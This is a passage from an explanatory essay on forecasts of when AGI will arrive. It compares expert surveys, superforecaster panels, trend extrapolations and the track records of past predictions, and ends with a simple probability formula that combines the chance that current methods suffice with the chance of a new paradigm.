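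The survey is also old for this field. Rossi's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models had just appeared. According to The Decoder, the weaknesses the panel saw in AI included long-term planning, continual learning and memory for past events. Models have since become much better at well-defined planning problems but not at lasting learning. It is hard to guess how the same people would answer today, especially since "current approaches" now include far more reinforcement learning.

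Researchers' attitudes may have changed too. In the AAAI survey, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were ready. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. The surveys used different samples and questions, so they can't precisely measure any change, and neither gives a date for AGI.

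### How researchers' dates have moved

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed people who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. It asks them when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when machines will be able to do every job. Grace's *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports the first results, and Sarma and colleagues compare the results of the two later surveys.

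| Survey | Even odds of machines doing every task | Even odds of machines doing every job |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, a period that included the transformer and GPT-3, researchers' forecast for when machines could do every task hardly changed, while their forecast for every job moved 28 years later. In the 2023 survey, the two dates moved 13 and 48 years earlier. The release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys probably explains much of that change. Forecasts that change this much in a year are a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, although the change shows that researchers had been surprised.

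For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers in 2023, about four times as many as in 2022, and checked whether the people who replied differed from those who didn't. Some of the answers contradict one another. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median respondent gave a 25% chance that AI would do every task better or more cheaply than people by the early 2030s. Yet the median chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was only 5%. A machine that can do every task can do an AI researcher's job, so the chance for the job should be at least as high.

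The medians also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as 10% by 2035, 50% by 2055 and 90% by 2120. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts have to fit a curve through each person's points and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgment. The medians also don't show how widely respondents disagreed. In the 2023 survey, about half of the individual dates for full automation fell between 2045 and sometime after 2120.

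### Forecasts made in 2026

The most detailed recent survey comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents their answers from April and May. It defines AGI as a system sold to the public that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labor.

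The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the expert median for the date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. Articles tend to quote the 2050 figure without the condition. Multiplying by 80% gives the experts about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so they would reach even odds in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

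LEAP also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, which comes closer than the AAAI or AI Impacts surveys to covering both methods and dates. But no large survey seems to have asked the same people whether scaling will suffice and when AGI will arrive, and then published how their answers relate. We therefore don't know when the 76% who doubt that scaling will suffice expect AGI to arrive.

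Groups closer to AI development and AI safety give much earlier dates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety let conference organizers publish their answers to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*. About half of their median dates for AGI fell between 2032 and 2037. A reader of the survey objected that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on AI safety, and this must account for at least some of the difference.

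Employees of AI companies are subject to a similar selection effect and also have a financial interest. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, but only 5% of American workers thought the same about their own work. Anthropic's staff may know more about AI, but their jobs are also unusually easy for AI to do.

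Some forecasters extrapolate from measurements instead of asking for opinions. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when AI will reach the level of an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Over three months, Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also reduced the length of the tasks that an Automated Coder must complete 80% of the time, from three years of human work to one year.

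In April 2026 the best 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours. Reaching a year of work, or roughly 2,000 hours, takes 10.4 doublings, which would end in autumn 2029 at 4 months each or early 2031 at 5.5 months each. Requiring three years of work instead of one would add only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster pace. Kokotajlo expects the Automated Coder in mid-2028, so he must also expect the doublings to speed up. That is possible if AI accelerates research, but Naam's comparison with companies' internal figures is a reason to expect a later date.

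Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, reached a similar result from several trends in the spring of 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he wrote that progress at the same pace would probably lead to something like AGI in three to four years, and that faster progress could lead to it in one to two.

On the forecasting website Metaculus, anyone can estimate when AI will pass a fixed set of tests. One well-known version requires the AI to assemble a model car and pass a long Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. Sarma and colleagues report that the typical forecast fell from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, even for versions that require robotics. A system could pass such tests without being able to do most jobs, so it makes sense that this date is earlier than LEAP's.

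The boldest forecasts often give a date for AGI without defining it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, discusses a two-word prediction, "AGI 2027", by the investor Nathan Benaich in the latest *State of AI Report*. Benaich checks his own predictions each year, and of the previous ten he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Lee objects that nobody can check this one, because Benaich doesn't define AGI. Benaich's firm also invests in AI companies. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think even superintelligent AI could arrive in 2027, because AI is speeding up AI research.

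| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all non-physical occupations, at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI safety leaders | AGI | 2032 to 2037 for about half of them |
| Metaculus | AI passes a fixed set of tests | about 2030 |
| Todd | "Something like AGI" | 2029 to 2030 if trends continue |
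| Kokotajlo | A company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI | mid-2028 |
| Benaich | AGI, undefined | 2027 |

A forecaster could expect an Automated Coder in 2028 and LEAP's version of AGI in the 2040s without contradiction. But different definitions don't explain the whole range of forecasts, since the safety leaders and the LEAP experts both gave dates for AGI, and those dates are about 15 years apart.

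### People who want new methods

Several prominent researchers doubt that scaling is enough but expect AGI fairly soon. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, counts Demis Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun among those who don't believe in pure scaling. In the autumn of 2024, Hassabis said AGI could come in as little as 10 years. In January 2025 he said three to five years, and he now expects it in two to three, so his expected date has stayed at around 2029 since early 2025. His company, Google DeepMind, develops both large language models and alternatives to them, so it could benefit whether or not scaling is enough.

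Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term "AGI", holds the same two opinions. In Fast Company's *The AI industry’s massive bet on transformer models may not be enough*, he says the whole industry is wasting resources by copying GPT. His main objection is that transformers can't learn continually. He says researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, are working on networks that might be able to, and he thinks AGI could arrive within a few years. Goertzel leads SingularityNET, which develops a rival kind of AI, so he has a commercial reason to say the large companies have chosen the wrong method.

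Sutskever, one of the creators of AlexNet, expects a longer wait. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a machine able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. He thinks current models generalize much worse than people do, and that progress again depends more on research ideas than on size. LeCun's 2024 estimate of "several years if not a decade", with a chance of much longer, is similar. His new company depends on world models, and his group's robot experiments give him some evidence for them. Both men have a financial interest in their ideas, but they also gave up a good deal when they left large companies to pursue them.

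Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since 2022 that scaling language models will not produce AGI and that researchers need new architectures. He considers the enormous spending on data centers a bad investment. His argument doesn't include a date for AGI.

In January 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. He later said he would bet that there is "another new architecture to find" that would bring as large a gain as the transformer did over LSTMs. Marcus presents the later remark as a concession, but the two statements are compatible, because one can believe that a much better architecture exists without believing that AGI needs it.

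Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage over LSTMs at 352-fold in large training runs. If effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, another gain of that size would equal a little under two and a half years of ordinary progress. That would be extremely valuable to OpenAI, but it would bring AGI only a few years closer unless the new architecture could also do something that transformers can't.

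### The case for a very long wait

Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives much longer odds than any of these researchers. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025) puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000, similar to the odds Bouchard gave in an essay a month earlier. Bouchard argues that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly and efficiently, not a large collection of skills, and that current AI learns very inefficiently and making it larger won't change that. Bouchard thinks a better paradigm will probably appear someday, but is extremely unlikely to go from discovery to working AGI within seven years.

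Children do learn from far less language than models do, but a machine might not have to learn as efficiently as a person to do the same work. It can practice a task millions of times, and every copy can use what one copy has learned. If the definition of AGI includes efficient learning, machines could do most office jobs before AGI existed.

AI can also change a lot in seven years. OpenAI published the first GPT in 2018, when hardly anyone outside the field had heard of such models, and by 2025 its successors could pass many graduate-level examinations. Bouchard reasonably replies that language models still weren't AGI seven years after the first GPT. If they had needed another two to seven years, the whole process would have taken 9 to 14. This supports a median wait of more than seven years for a new paradigm, but not odds of 1 in 1,000 for a shorter wait.

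Some of the supporting evidence has also changed. In late 2025 Bouchard wrote that models hadn't had novel ideas, but would deserve credit for one if they could read the mathematical literature and produce new proofs. Within a year they did. This doesn't refute the claim about learning efficiency, but it is a good reason to trust a very confident estimate less.

### Forecasts that have come due

AI forecasters have a reputation for promising too much, and some evidence supports it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. By September 2026 the deadlines for five had passed, and only one had proved right: that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Geoffrey Hinton wrongly predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any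 human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this was true inside Anthropic and some other companies, but it was false of programming in general.

The five predictions in the ledger are a tiny sample, deliberately chosen because they were the most publicized. Forecasters who answered a wider range of precise questions usually underestimated AI progress instead. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares his own forecasts and those of superforecasters, researchers and company leaders with what happened over 18 months.

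| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, above most others) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, above most others) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Over 3 hours by spring 2026 |
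| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, which over 1,000 researchers answered. Their forecast was about 28 years too late for an event that happened less than two years after the survey. Todd had given the event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who expected such progress in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

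Forecasters have underestimated AI progress in other cases too. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that OpenAI's o3 had reached 24% on FrontierMath by the end of 2024, already above forecasters' median prediction for the end of 2025. Skeptics have also underestimated what models can learn from text. In 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves the objects on it, but within about a year GPT-4 could explain this.

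Todd finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when they predict something within six months, it is more reasonable to expect it in 6 to 18 months. Forecasters who expected only small effects on employment and economic output were right. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the results favor his own position, though he is frank about his errors.

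Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about whether a machine with excellent scores could run a company or do a scientist's job.

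Most of the surprises were also in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. Forecasters have good reason to expect faster progress in these fields than they once did. The record is much weaker evidence about physical work or learning on the job, and nobody can yet compare a forecast of AGI with the date it actually arrives.

### Combining the two questions

A person who doubts that current methods suffice still has to estimate how soon new ones might arrive. We can put both estimates into one formula for the chance of AGI within five years:

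P = p × a + (1 − p) × q × s

Here p is the chance that current methods suffice for AGI, and a is the chance that, if so, they produce it within five years. If they don't suffice, q is the chance that a new paradigm appears within three years, leaving two years to scale it up, and s is the chance that this paradigm is enough for AGI.

Suppose p and a are both 50% and q is 25%, Alexander's estimate from Lindy's law. Current methods then contribute 50% × 50%, or 25%. If the new paradigm is certain to be enough, it contributes 50% × 25%, or 12.5%, for a total of 37.5%. If it has a 50% chance of being enough, it contributes 6.25%, and the total is about 31%. These inputs are only illustrations, but they make it easy to see what a disagreement is about. The next table varies p and holds a and q fixed.

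| Chance that current methods suffice (p) | AGI within five years, if a new paradigm is sure to suffice | AGI within five years, if it has an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47.5% | 46% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 31% |
| 10% | 27.5% | 16% |
| 0% | 25% | 12.5% |

Someone who is certain that scaling will fail still gets a 1 in 8 to 1 in 4 chance of AGI within five years. To get below 1 in 1,000, as Bouchard does, they would have to give a new paradigm less than a 1 in 250 chance of sufficing, or think that a new paradigm is far less likely to appear. Someone completely confident in current methods gets only 50%, because AGI might still take longer than five years.

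The formula leaves out some possibilities. A new paradigm that appears in the fourth year might need only one year to scale up, since the data centers already exist. A new paradigm might also speed up AGI even if current methods would eventually have been enough. Both possibilities would raise the total. But developers might need more than two years to scale up a paradigm that runs badly on GPUs, which would lower the total.

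How much p matters depends on how likely a new paradigm is to work in time. If q rises from 25% to 50% and the paradigm is sure to suffice, the total is 50% whatever p is, so the question AAAI asked has no bearing on the date. If q is close to zero, the total is almost entirely p × a, and that question matters a great deal. Hassabis and Bouchard both doubt that scaling is enough, so most of the difference between their forecasts must come from what they expect of methods that don't exist yet.
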